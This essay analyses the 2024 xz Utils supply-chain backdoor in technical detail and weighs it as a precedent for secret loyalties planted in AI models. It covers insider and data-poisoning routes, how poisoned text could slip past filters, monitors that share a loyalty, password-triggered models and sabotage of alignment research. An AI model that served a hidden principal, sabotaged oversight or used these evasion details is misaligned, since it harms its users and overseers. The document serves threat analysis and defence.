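# The XZ Utils backdoor as a precedent for secret loyalties planted in AI systems

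## How the xz backdoor was planted, how it worked and how it was found

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files without losing data. It comes with nearly every Linux distribution, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. In February 2024, a contributor who had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust published a release that contained a backdoor, a function deliberately hidden in software to give someone access or control that the system's owners did not intend. On an affected machine, whoever held a particular secret key could run any command without logging in. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor about five weeks later, when it had reached mostly test versions of the distributions.

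*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes the xz backdoor as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. A supply-chain attack goes through a component that other people build into their own systems. The case also bears on whether an insider could hide a loyalty in an AI model, and even details such as which file was in which archive matter to that question.

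### Why a compression library could reach the login server

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. It shrinks files to about 70% of the size that gzip, an older tool, would give, and it became a common choice for software archives and Linux kernel images. The compression code is in liblzma, a library that other programs load to use its functions. Almost 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu depend on it. By 2022 Collin was maintaining all of this more or less alone, as an unpaid hobby.

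The attacker's target was a different program, sshd, the OpenSSH server that administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions patch sshd to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The patch brings in the library libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. Freund (2024) described this chain in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the backdoor public. As a result of these dependencies, a compression library ran inside the program that controls remote logins, which nobody had planned. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not apply the patch, so their login servers never loaded the library.

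### Two years of useful patches

The GitHub account JiaT75 was created in January 2021, and its owner first contributed to other projects. The same person or group, using the name "Jia Tan", sent a first patch to the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a harmless file of editor settings. More patches followed, and they look fine in hindsight. Collin merged the first of them on 7 February 2022.

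Then other people began to complain. On 22 April 2022 someone called "Jigar Kumar" objected that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged. In May someone called "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the mailing list that the project was unpaid. Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to somebody else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

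Nobody has proved who wrote these emails. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably sock puppets, false accounts set up to push Collin into sharing control, and that seems the best reading. It is harder to tell how much difference the pressure made, because Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches when the first complaint arrived, and by 19 May, before the harshest messages, he was talking of a bigger role for Jia Tan.

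Jia Tan then gained access in steps. He or she joined the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October 2022 and was merging changes directly by 30 December. Collin built his last release before the attack, 5.4.1, in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next one, 5.4.2, on 18 March. Two days later Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz to receive its reports on xz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs. In January 2024 the project's website moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan controlled it.

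Jia Tan's career was not very unusual, though it looks damning in a list. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) searched the contribution records of xz and a control group of comparable projects for newcomers who had merged their own changes without review. Jia Tan had done so 24 times, starting ten months after first contributing. The final search picked out four of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes, and the three besides Jia Tan turned out to be legitimate. One of those three had started merging their own changes without review after two months and had done so 43 times.

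In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" submitted a change to liblzma that the backdoor later depended on. It let the library choose between versions of a function while a program was starting up, which was defensible as a speed optimisation. Collin reworked the final change, and Jia Tan merged it. Jansen left no other trace online until returning in 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

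### From test files to a running command

The backdoor came in several parts, and a reader who looked at any one of them would have learned little.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added new files to the project's public code repository. They went into a folder of test files, some valid and some deliberately damaged, for checking that the decompressor handles both. Such files look like random data, and the project's README, which predates Jia Tan, said that many had been made by hand and had no more readable source. One of the new files, which appeared to be a corrupt archive, contained a disguised script. Another contained a second script and the compiled backdoor, hidden among junk data. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

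The code that unpacked the test files was never in the repository. Distributions often build from a release tarball, the archive of source code that a project publishes for each version. Tarballs routinely include generated build files that the repository lacks, so an extra one doesn't look suspicious. The tarball for version 5.6.0, which Jia Tan published on 24 February, contained an altered copy of a standard build file, build-to-host.m4. Collin (2024), in *XZ Utils backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed the tarballs for both backdoored versions, and noted that the test files are harmless without the code that unpacks them.

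What happened when a distribution built the package is clearest in Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky:

1. The altered build file swapped certain bytes in the "corrupt" archive, which repaired it, then decompressed the archive and ran the script inside.
2. The script checked that it was running on Linux and inside the intended build process. Then it cut the second file into pieces, alternately discarding 1,024 bytes and keeping 2,048, and unscrambled what remained into another script.
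3. This second script made stricter checks. It continued only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines, with the usual GNU compiler and linker, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format that Fedora uses). Freund suspected that this last condition was there to frustrate investigators.
4. If everything matched, the second script decrypted the compiled backdoor and linked it into liblzma. To connect the two it deleted one underscore from the name of a function that liblzma calls at startup, so that the call went to the attacker's code.

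The finished library compressed files as before. When sshd started and loaded it, the planted code ran very early, while the table that records where each function sits in memory could still be changed. The code checked that the program was sshd and looked for signs of debugging tools. If both checks passed, it redirected the table's entry for a function named RSA_public_decrypt. Despite the function's name, sshd uses it to verify signatures when someone tries to log in with an RSA key, a common kind of cryptographic key.

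From then on, a specially made key could act as the backdoor's trigger, the input or circumstance that sets it off. An attacker would connect and offer a certificate whose public key contained an encrypted command. The planted code decrypted the contents and checked them for a valid signature from the attacker's private key. If it found one, it passed the command to the operating system before any login. Otherwise, sshd carried on normally.

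The backdoor contained only a public key, which can check a signature but not make one, so even an expert who had taken the code apart could not use it on anybody's server. The signature also covered the server's identity, so a command recorded on one machine would fail on another. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda described most of this in a preliminary analysis that Patrakov (2024) copied into the thread Freund had started. Valsorda added that because the server behaved normally towards everyone but the attacker, nobody could write a reliable scanner to find infected machines over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. A later Kaspersky study, Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, found that the code could also suppress or falsify log entries about the attacker's connections.

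### Half a second

On 27 February, Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40. Two days later, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, sshd would no longer have loaded liblzma. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker heard about this plan early and rushed as a result.

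The backdoor had defects, possibly because it was rushed. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began to show errors on Red Hat's distributions that pointed to the function through which the backdoor entered. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox considers a decoy. The next day Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing the two test files, and said the old ones had come from random data that could not be reproduced. Version 5.6.1 was released the same day.

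Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database for Microsoft, was running a development version of Debian. Freund had seen Valgrind errors and noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that should fail in 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8, because the planted code searched tables of function names in memory each time sshd started. Freund at first took this for an ordinary performance problem, as Nealon recounts, and later for a compromise of Debian's package.

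The slowdown vanished when Freund started sshd by hand, outside systemd, and returned only when the environment was stripped down to what the backdoor required. Freund then recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two paths diverged. That led to liblzma, and from there to the tarball and the test files. Freund had not set out to do a security review, and mentioned in the message not being a security researcher or a reverse engineer.

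Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March, and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor received the identifier CVE-2024-3094 and the maximum severity score of 10.

### Which systems had it, and how it was withdrawn

Debian had taken 5.6.0 into its "unstable" branch on 26 February and into "testing" on 5 March. Red Hat confirmed that the bad versions had shipped in Fedora Rawhide, the rolling development edition, and in the Fedora 40 beta. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue entry *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* adds Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch, along with the package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc. A system could carry the files without being open to attack. Arch, for example, had the package, but its sshd did not load liblzma.

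Debian reverted to the older 5.4.5 code on 28 March and two days later stopped its build machines to reinstall them, in case the malicious code had compromised them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised everyone to downgrade, according to SANS's *Malicious Code Founds in xz utils* (2024). Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, delayed the beta of Ubuntu 24.04 by a week and rebuilt all its packages, although no finished Ubuntu release had contained the backdoor. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin reviewed the code and published clean releases on 29 May.

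Copies of the backdoor remained online after the clean-up. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found it in at least 35 ready-made system images on Docker Hub, a public download site. Debian's developers chose to leave their images up as historical artefacts, reasoning that nobody should be running such old development builds.

### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, who may have been more than one person. In July 2026, FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026) reported that Jia Tan was still unidentified and that there were no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought it unlikely because Jia Tan had discussed the false "fixes" with other developers over several weeks.

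Many people assume that a state was responsible, but the evidence is circumstantial. In *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier inferred state involvement from the operation's sophistication. The researcher Dave Aitel suggested APT29, a hacking group that analysts tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Patience, money and skill fit an intelligence agency, but they would also fit a well-funded criminal group. An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that nothing indicated whether the culprit was a government, a gang or a lone developer.

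Attempts to locate Jia Tan from commit timestamps have made little progress. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) disputed a popular theory that placed Jia Tan in UTC+2 or UTC+3, and pointed out that commits at unusual hours around the two backdoored releases might mean a second programmer was using the account. But the timestamps come from the contributor's own computer, and nobody verifies them. Down (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, argued that any reasonably competent agency would have disguised them.

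In a 2024 article for the Australian news site The Nightly, *Chinese Government official’s son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies*, King described private chat messages in which an unnamed Chinese hacker took credit for the attack and mentioned two accomplices. No independent confirmation has surfaced. The messages date from 48 hours after Freund's announcement, when anyone could have read how the backdoor worked, so the boast required no inside knowledge.

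## The claim about secretly loyal AI, and what xz shows about insiders

Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, and some researchers worry that an insider could hide a secret loyalty in an AI model. A secret loyalty is a deliberately instilled and undisclosed tendency of the model to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the "principal". The principal might be a hostile state, an AI company executive or somebody else with power.

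*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains how such a loyalty could bring down a government. It covers how one person or a small group could seize a state with the help of AI that outperforms the best human experts, and it identifies three risk factors: secret loyalties, AI that is openly loyal to a leader, and only a few people being able to use the most powerful systems.

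### How a loyalty would reach the military

Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Unlike a spy, a model can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, so an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

Foreign adversaries, government officials and senior employees might all plant a loyalty, but the authors think that an executive at a leading AI company is the likeliest culprit. Chief executives have great authority over their companies. They could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models and give productivity as the reason. The path from there to a coup has four steps:

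1. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems that openly follow the chief executive's orders.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. No human employee needs to know.
3. That generation develops its own successors and passes the loyalty on. This is easier than the original planting, when other models might have noticed and objected.
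4. The armed forces buy robots and drones that run on the company's models, or that contractors designed with them. The principal can then order a coup at any time.

Military buyers would test what they bought, but the authors fear the tests would come too late, because the company's internal models could already have put a great deal of work into passing them.

Davidson and colleagues did not think anyone could easily plant a secret loyalty in an AI system in 2025. Researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. They conceded that planting a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be "very difficult".

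They gave two reasons to expect that to change. The first is that more capable models could have subtler loyalties, which would be harder to find. They admitted that detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models and training data. The second is that once AI systems do the research, an executive can have them do all the work of planting a loyalty, and few people will be watching the development process.

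### Who has made the comparison with xz

Davidson and colleagues do not cite xz or any work about it. As evidence that hidden aims are technically possible, they point to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to conceal their true goals until they could act on them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also discusses secret loyalties, and its main text does not mention xz either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite historical precedents other than xz. Their examples of sabotage by states are Stuxnet, which targeted a nuclear weapons programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They also cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of misconduct by executives.

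Anyone who treats xz as a precedent for secret loyalties is therefore making a further argument, and these authors are not responsible for its faults. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A patient planter can win enough trust to change a system on which many other people rely.
2. Someone with that access can hide a function that colleagues and users overlook.
3. Both of these things are also possible inside an AI company, despite its larger staff and better security.
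4. The planter can hide a loyalty there, and not just a fixed response to a trigger.
5. The loyalty can last and spread until it reaches systems that matter, such as an army's.

The xz case establishes the first two premises, because Jia Tan did both things. A sceptic can no longer object, as they could before 2024, that nobody would spend two years on useful patches to plant a backdoor.

We cannot tell from xz alone how common such operations are. We would expect one known case if there had been a single attempt that was certain to be discovered, or if there had been fifty attempts that each had a one-in-fifty chance of discovery.

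The missing cases could also mislead in either direction. A backdoor that slows down logins is easier to find than one that doesn't, so the attackers we know about may be the clumsier ones. But a stranger who spent a year trying to win a maintainer's trust and failed would leave no record that anybody recognised as a failed attack, so counting only attacks that reached a release makes infiltration look easier than it is. The xz backdoor did get into a release, but Freund found it before it reached most of the machines it was meant for, and as far as anyone knows, the operation as a whole failed.

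The xz case doesn't support the fourth premise. Jia Tan's code was written to wait for a command and run it, and a human attacker would have made every decision. Davidson and colleagues explicitly exclude a few preset behaviours of that kind from their definition of a secret loyalty.

The fifth gets some support. The backdoor reached login servers through dependencies that nobody had planned, and contractors who all build on one company's model would be exposed in a similar way. But the xz backdoor could not pass itself on to the next version. Jia Tan had to put the repaired copy into version 5.6.1 by hand, while the path to a coup depends on models that pass their loyalty on to later versions themselves.

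That leaves the third premise, which depends on who the planter is and on what the company does to stop them.

### Four kinds of planter

Jia Tan faced few obstacles and risked little. The project had one active maintainer, who was unpaid and unwell. Nobody interviewed Jia Tan or asked for a legal name. When the plot failed, the known penalty was a suspended GitHub account.

An employee of an AI company, by contrast, is known to the employer, works among many colleagues who understand the system, and could go to prison. Banerjee and Aarne think this provides some deterrence, but they note a gap in American law. Espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably rely on a computer-fraud statute, which, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, has never been tested against an employee who used authorized access to subvert a model.

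But the employee starts with the kind of access that took Jia Tan more than a year to get. Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour covertly. The employee may be able to study the filters the company uses to catch such examples, and could then write ones that get through. These would be most useful in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. Most of the data for this stage is private, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less carefully because they expect poisoned data to come from the public internet.

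Davidson and colleagues rate an attack by insiders as "moderately likely" and one by states as even more likely. The two overlap, since a state can recruit an employee. They think it likely that major powers will have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and say that a few could accomplish a lot with enough hackers and researchers supporting them from home. Jia Tan most resembles a state-backed insider of this kind, if a state was behind xz, which nobody has proved.

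The xz case has much less bearing on executives. Jia Tan needed patience because a newcomer to an open-source project has no authority. A chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose, unlike Jia Tan, who prepared for two years.

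At present, an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would need people to prepare the data and run the training, and any of them could refuse or go to the press. The Volkswagen case shows that this protection is incomplete. The company sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so the manufacturer itself planted a hidden function in its product. That seems to me a closer precedent than xz for the planter who most worries Davidson and colleagues.

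An outsider who only supplies public data needs no one's trust, because AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then get past its safety rules.

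Planting a backdoor can take very little poisoned text. Anthropic researchers, whom Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that 250 malicious documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, those documents total roughly 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. To get that many tokens past the filter, the attacker would have to publish a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the training data.

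This calculation concerns simple backdoors and assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. Outsiders cannot control which of their documents a company uses or how later training changes the effect, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether anyone could instil a sophisticated loyalty this way. Filters may also work better than they fear. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples in its experiments.

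An outsider could also repeat the xz attack almost exactly by becoming a maintainer of open-source software that an AI company uses. Banerjee and Aarne list supply-chain compromise as one way a state could get in. This would give the attacker a foothold on the company's machines, but they would still have to train a loyalty into a model.

### Would the proposed safeguards have stopped Jia Tan?

Davidson and colleagues recommend several measures to make planting harder. Three of them are easy to try out on xz.

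**Separation of duties** means that different teams control different stages of development. Jia Tan wrote code, merged it, built the release tarballs and signed them. If someone else had built the tarballs from the public repository, they would not have contained the altered build file, and the poisoned test files would have had no effect. This would have stopped the attack in the form it took, though Jia Tan might have found another way.

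Separating author from approver works only if they are really different people. "Hans Jansen" and Jia Tan, nominally a separate author and approver, may well have been one person. An AI company knows that its employees are different people, but it loses that safeguard if copies of one model both write and approve the code. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control the different stages even after AI can do all the work.

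**Review of all code by several people** might not have caught the xz backdoor. The attack was split between the test files and the tarball, so a conscientious reviewer could have read every line of source code in the repository and found nothing wrong. To catch Jia Tan, reviewers would have had to compare the tarball with the repository and ask where the test files came from. The equivalent in an AI company is to examine the training data and the code that generated it, and Davidson and colleagues ask for auditors to have both. But the data for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, too many for any team of people to read.

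A fingerprint of a finished AI model is a short code computed from its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. If anyone alters the weights afterwards, the code no longer matches. It can't detect anything planted during training, because a compromised model's fingerprint is as valid as a clean one's. Similarly, Jia Tan's signatures on the xz tarballs were genuine and proved who had made the files, but that person was the attacker.

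A company also can't simply take fingerprints earlier. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable version to compare them with. They suggest research into training runs that an independent auditor could repeat exactly. Repeating a run would expose an undeclared input, but not a poisoned one that the company had listed in good faith. Similarly, anyone who rebuilt xz from Jia Tan's tarball under the right conditions would have got the backdoor again.

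Fingerprints do protect against a cruder attack, in which someone swaps the approved model for another. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent this. If so, an attacker would find it easier to train a disloyal copy separately and swap it for the model that passed the audit than to poison the training data. Forethought wants companies to prevent such swaps, audit the finished model and keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. It thinks they will more likely than not be doing all three by the time an attack could be catastrophic, partly because AI will have sped up the engineering.

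These safeguards help little if the person planting the loyalty controls them. Jia Tan had arranged to receive Google's bug reports on xz, and an executive could do far more. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of their measures. They reply that a company cannot cancel some of them on its own, such as terms in a government contract, and that even obstacles a leader could remove would deter an opportunist. This is plausible, but it is an argument about human motives, and the xz case provides no evidence for or against it.

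### How much of AI development people still do

The concession by Davidson and colleagues (2025) depended partly on how much human work it took to plant a loyalty. AI companies have since automated a great deal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the figures that the companies have published.

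Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, was merging in November 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour.

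People review very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that humans examine about 0.0001% of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions were escalated for review.

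These percentages understate the oversight, because automated monitors go through the transcripts first and people concentrate on the suspicious ones. But if the monitoring model shared the secret loyalty, or if whoever planted it knew what the model overlooked, the 50 transcripts that reached a human would leave out the incriminating ones.

The automation that was hypothetical in *AI-Enabled Coups* is therefore well under way but not complete. People still set the broad direction of research at these companies and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues note that senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, make the release decisions. Requiring a human to make these decisions could stop a disloyal engineer or a compromised model, but it gives little protection against a disloyal chief executive.

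## A fixed backdoor in code and a loyalty trained into a model

Jia Tan worked hard to make the xz backdoor difficult to read. Securelist found that even the public key was disguised as part of the program's machine instructions. But once analysts had the file, they could work out what it did, including what early analysis had missed. Filippo Valsorda's early notes, which Patrakov passed on, described the backdoor as a way to run commands, not a way to bypass the login. Kaspersky's analysts later found that the code could also let the attacker log in with any username and password.

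An AI model has no such code to take apart. Training sets its weights, and a loyalty would not appear among them as a readable instruction. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas poisoned training data alters what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark. Cruder tampering is easier to spot. Setting some of the weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly perform worse than its saved earlier versions. A tendency that comes from training produces neither of these signs. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to, but nobody can yet list from the weights everything the model would do on somebody's behalf.

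A fixed backdoor in code and a loyalty trained into a model also behave differently. In a note to *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues distinguish secret loyalties from trojans, which are backdoors that make a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal model serves its principal flexibly, so it could act for them in situations that whoever planted the loyalty never thought of.

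### Two axes, and where xz falls on them

Many possible cases lie between a trojan and a full loyalty, so Joe Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two axes in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Activation breadth is the range of conditions that activate a loyalty. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions for the principal rather than carrying out one fixed in advance. In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, activation runs from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to a model that continuously assesses its situation, and action runs from a single preset act to whatever the model thinks best.

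The four corners look like this:

- **Narrow activation, fixed action.** Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield, and then fails to attack.
- **Narrow activation, open action.** Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, describes a model that notices when it is doing research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended. It sabotages the work and makes sure that the next model inherits its loyalty.
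- **Broad activation, fixed action.** Whenever a request would benefit the principal, the model complies, even if it would normally refuse.
- **Broad activation, open action.** The model is always looking for ways to help the principal, and takes any that it considers unlikely to get it caught.

Banerjee worries about every kind of secret loyalty except the first. Experiments have mostly tested loyalties close to that first kind, and in May 2026 it was still an open question whether anyone could build the broader kinds with existing methods.

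Even a narrow loyalty can require some judgement. The model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* was loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even through political violence or sabotage. It behaved like an ordinary assistant with everyone else. No password triggered the behaviour, so the model had to infer from the conversation what the user believed and who would gain.

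The xz backdoor is far easier to place on the first axis because its trigger, a command signed with one private key, was about as narrow as a trigger can be.

The backdoor's place on the second axis is less obvious. The planted code ran any signed command it received, so by the definition its action was fixed. But the attacker could have used it to copy files, install another program or shut the machine down, and could have waited until the day of the attack to decide. The axis measures how much the *model* chooses, and here a person would have made all the choices. Whoever plants the drone's hidden behavior, by contrast, has to decide what the drone will do before it leaves the factory.

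The nearest AI counterpart to the xz backdoor is a model that drops its safety rules when given a password and then follows whatever instructions come next. Researchers call a model without such rules "helpful-only". As with xz, the person using the backdoor decides at the time what to do with it.

A model with a secret loyalty activated by a password would be more useful to an attacker than the xz backdoor in one respect. Anyone using the xz backdoor had to know which commands to send, but a capable model could work out the steps from a loose request. The password would be less secure than the private key needed to use Jia Tan's backdoor, because anyone who learned the password could use it on every copy of the model.

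Researchers have disagreed about whether a password-triggered model counts as a secret loyalty. Banerjee excluded such models in October 2025, calling them a weak form that was not dangerous enough to matter much, but in May 2026 listed them as "a related example" next to loyalties with narrow activation. Between those dates, Forethought included them among the three attacks it worried about most. It considered them much less worrying than real loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. An insider with the password could use the model to plant a real loyalty in later models, or to take over the monitoring models that might report the attack.

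A model that obeys anyone with the password has no principal, so strictly speaking it has no loyalty. The xz case is therefore a good precedent for a password-triggered model, but only an indirect one for a secret loyalty.

### Is a loyalty really a different kind of thing?

Joe Kwon has argued that it is, and that methods developed for ordinary backdoors will not be enough.

With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides in advance what sets it off and what happens next. Some newer backdoors respond to the meaning of a text instead of a fixed string, but the attacker has still chosen the response. A loyalty without a password has no fixed trigger, and the model acts when it judges the moment is right. It might act in one situation and hold back in a very similar one because someone could be checking.

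Kwon next argues that a loyal model must represent its principal. It has to distinguish that actor from others, encode some information about what they want, and give their interests special weight. The xz code needed no such representation. It could check that a command came from the holder of the key, but it contained no information about who that was or what they wanted.

A loyal model must also deliberate before it acts, considering whether there is an opportunity, what would help and how risky it would be. It may have to do this even on the many occasions when it then does nothing. Kwon concedes that the line between reflex and deliberation is blurry, because a model could write out its goal as a learned reflex and then reason from it.

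Finally, Kwon expects a loyalty to need more training data than a simple backdoor. A few hundred documents can be enough for the backdoor because the model has only one association to learn. A loyalty is a goal, so it has to carry over to situations that the data never covered.

A commenter strongly disagreed with this last point. They imagined simply telling a model that it secretly served the Chinese Communist Party and that an unexpected mention of bluebells meant it was time to act. The model would already know what the party is, roughly what it wants, how a secret supporter would behave and when a mention of bluebells is unexpected. Training data contains many accounts of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hid an agenda, so the commenter expected a fairly small amount of training to bring out the same behaviour.

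Kwon accepted that the model would not have to learn these facts and that the original wording had been imprecise. But knowing how a loyal agent would behave doesn't make a model loyal, and Kwon thought the hard part was making it pursue the principal's interests, including in work that looks nothing like its training examples. Kwon still thought this would take more data than a simple backdoor, but said how much more was an open question.

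Some of the best evidence on this dispute comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained a model on harmless-looking details from Adolf Hitler's life, without giving his name, and the model began to answer as Hitler. They could also limit this behaviour to requests with a certain formatting. In another experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent aims of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it took on the murderous aims of the Terminator in the first film, the opposite of those it was trained to pursue. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data.

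These results support the commenter on knowledge, because the model filled in a whole character, including his views, from a few hints. The results are weaker evidence about loyalty, because a model can answer questions as Hitler without making plans, hiding them or waiting for a better moment. Kwon made this objection, and the commenter replied that a hidden party loyalist seemed no more complicated to instil than a hidden Hitler. Both agreed that only an experiment could settle the question.

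An incident with xAI's Grok 4 also suggests that models need little help in working out whom to favour. In July 2025, users found that the model was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, since nobody had instilled it on purpose, but the model had still deferred to a powerful person without being taught to.

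Someone planting a loyalty would also need it to be precise, but a model can generalise it too broadly. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee imagines someone who tries to make a model quietly favour Kim Jong Un on questions about Korea, and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the plot. Researchers have seen similar accidental generalisation in models they trained on insecure computer code, which began to endorse violence and to assert that AI should enslave humans.

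Banerjee doubts that this will hold attackers back for long, because the loyalty to a politician described above did not spill over into other conversations. Neither did a fondness for the United Kingdom that another team trained into a model. But liking a country is very different from scheming for it, and neither experiment tested whether an open-ended loyalty would spill over.

Banerjee and Aarne think that basic backdoors and sophisticated loyalties differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the attack might be technically identical. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a crude bias and a stronger one a goal that it pursues somewhat strategically. If they are right, the differences Kwon describes are real, but they have more to do with what a capable model does with a loyalty than with how much harder the loyalty is to plant.

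### A backdoor that copied itself

A loyalty would be most dangerous if it could pass from one model to the next. The xz backdoor could not copy itself into new versions, but a much older one could. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The backdoor was in a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into machine code that a computer can run.

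The trick has four steps:

1. Write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This is possible in most languages, and the program can carry any amount of extra text that it copies along with itself.
2. Notice that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so each version had to compile the next. To teach it a new symbol, "\v" for a vertical tab, Thompson first had to write the tab's numerical code, 11, into the source. After compiling that once, Thompson could replace the number with "\v", because the working compiler now knew what it meant. The number 11 was no longer anywhere in the source.
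3. Change the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a second password of the attacker's choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this quickly.
4. Add a further change that makes the compiler recognise *its own* source and insert both changes, using the method from step 1. Compile this version, install it, and delete both changes from the source.

From then on, clean source code produces a compromised compiler, which produces a compromised login program, so reading the source of either will not reveal the backdoor.

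Thompson actually built this backdoor, probably in 1975. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) examines the code, which Cox obtained from Thompson and which is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The compromised compiler was 12,918 bytes, compared with 10,724 for the clean one. Cox installed it on a simulated Unix machine, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the planted password.

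In the 1970s Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compromised compiler. They noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow slightly as it recompiled itself. They eventually got a clean compiler, but according to Thompson they never found out what had been in the old one.

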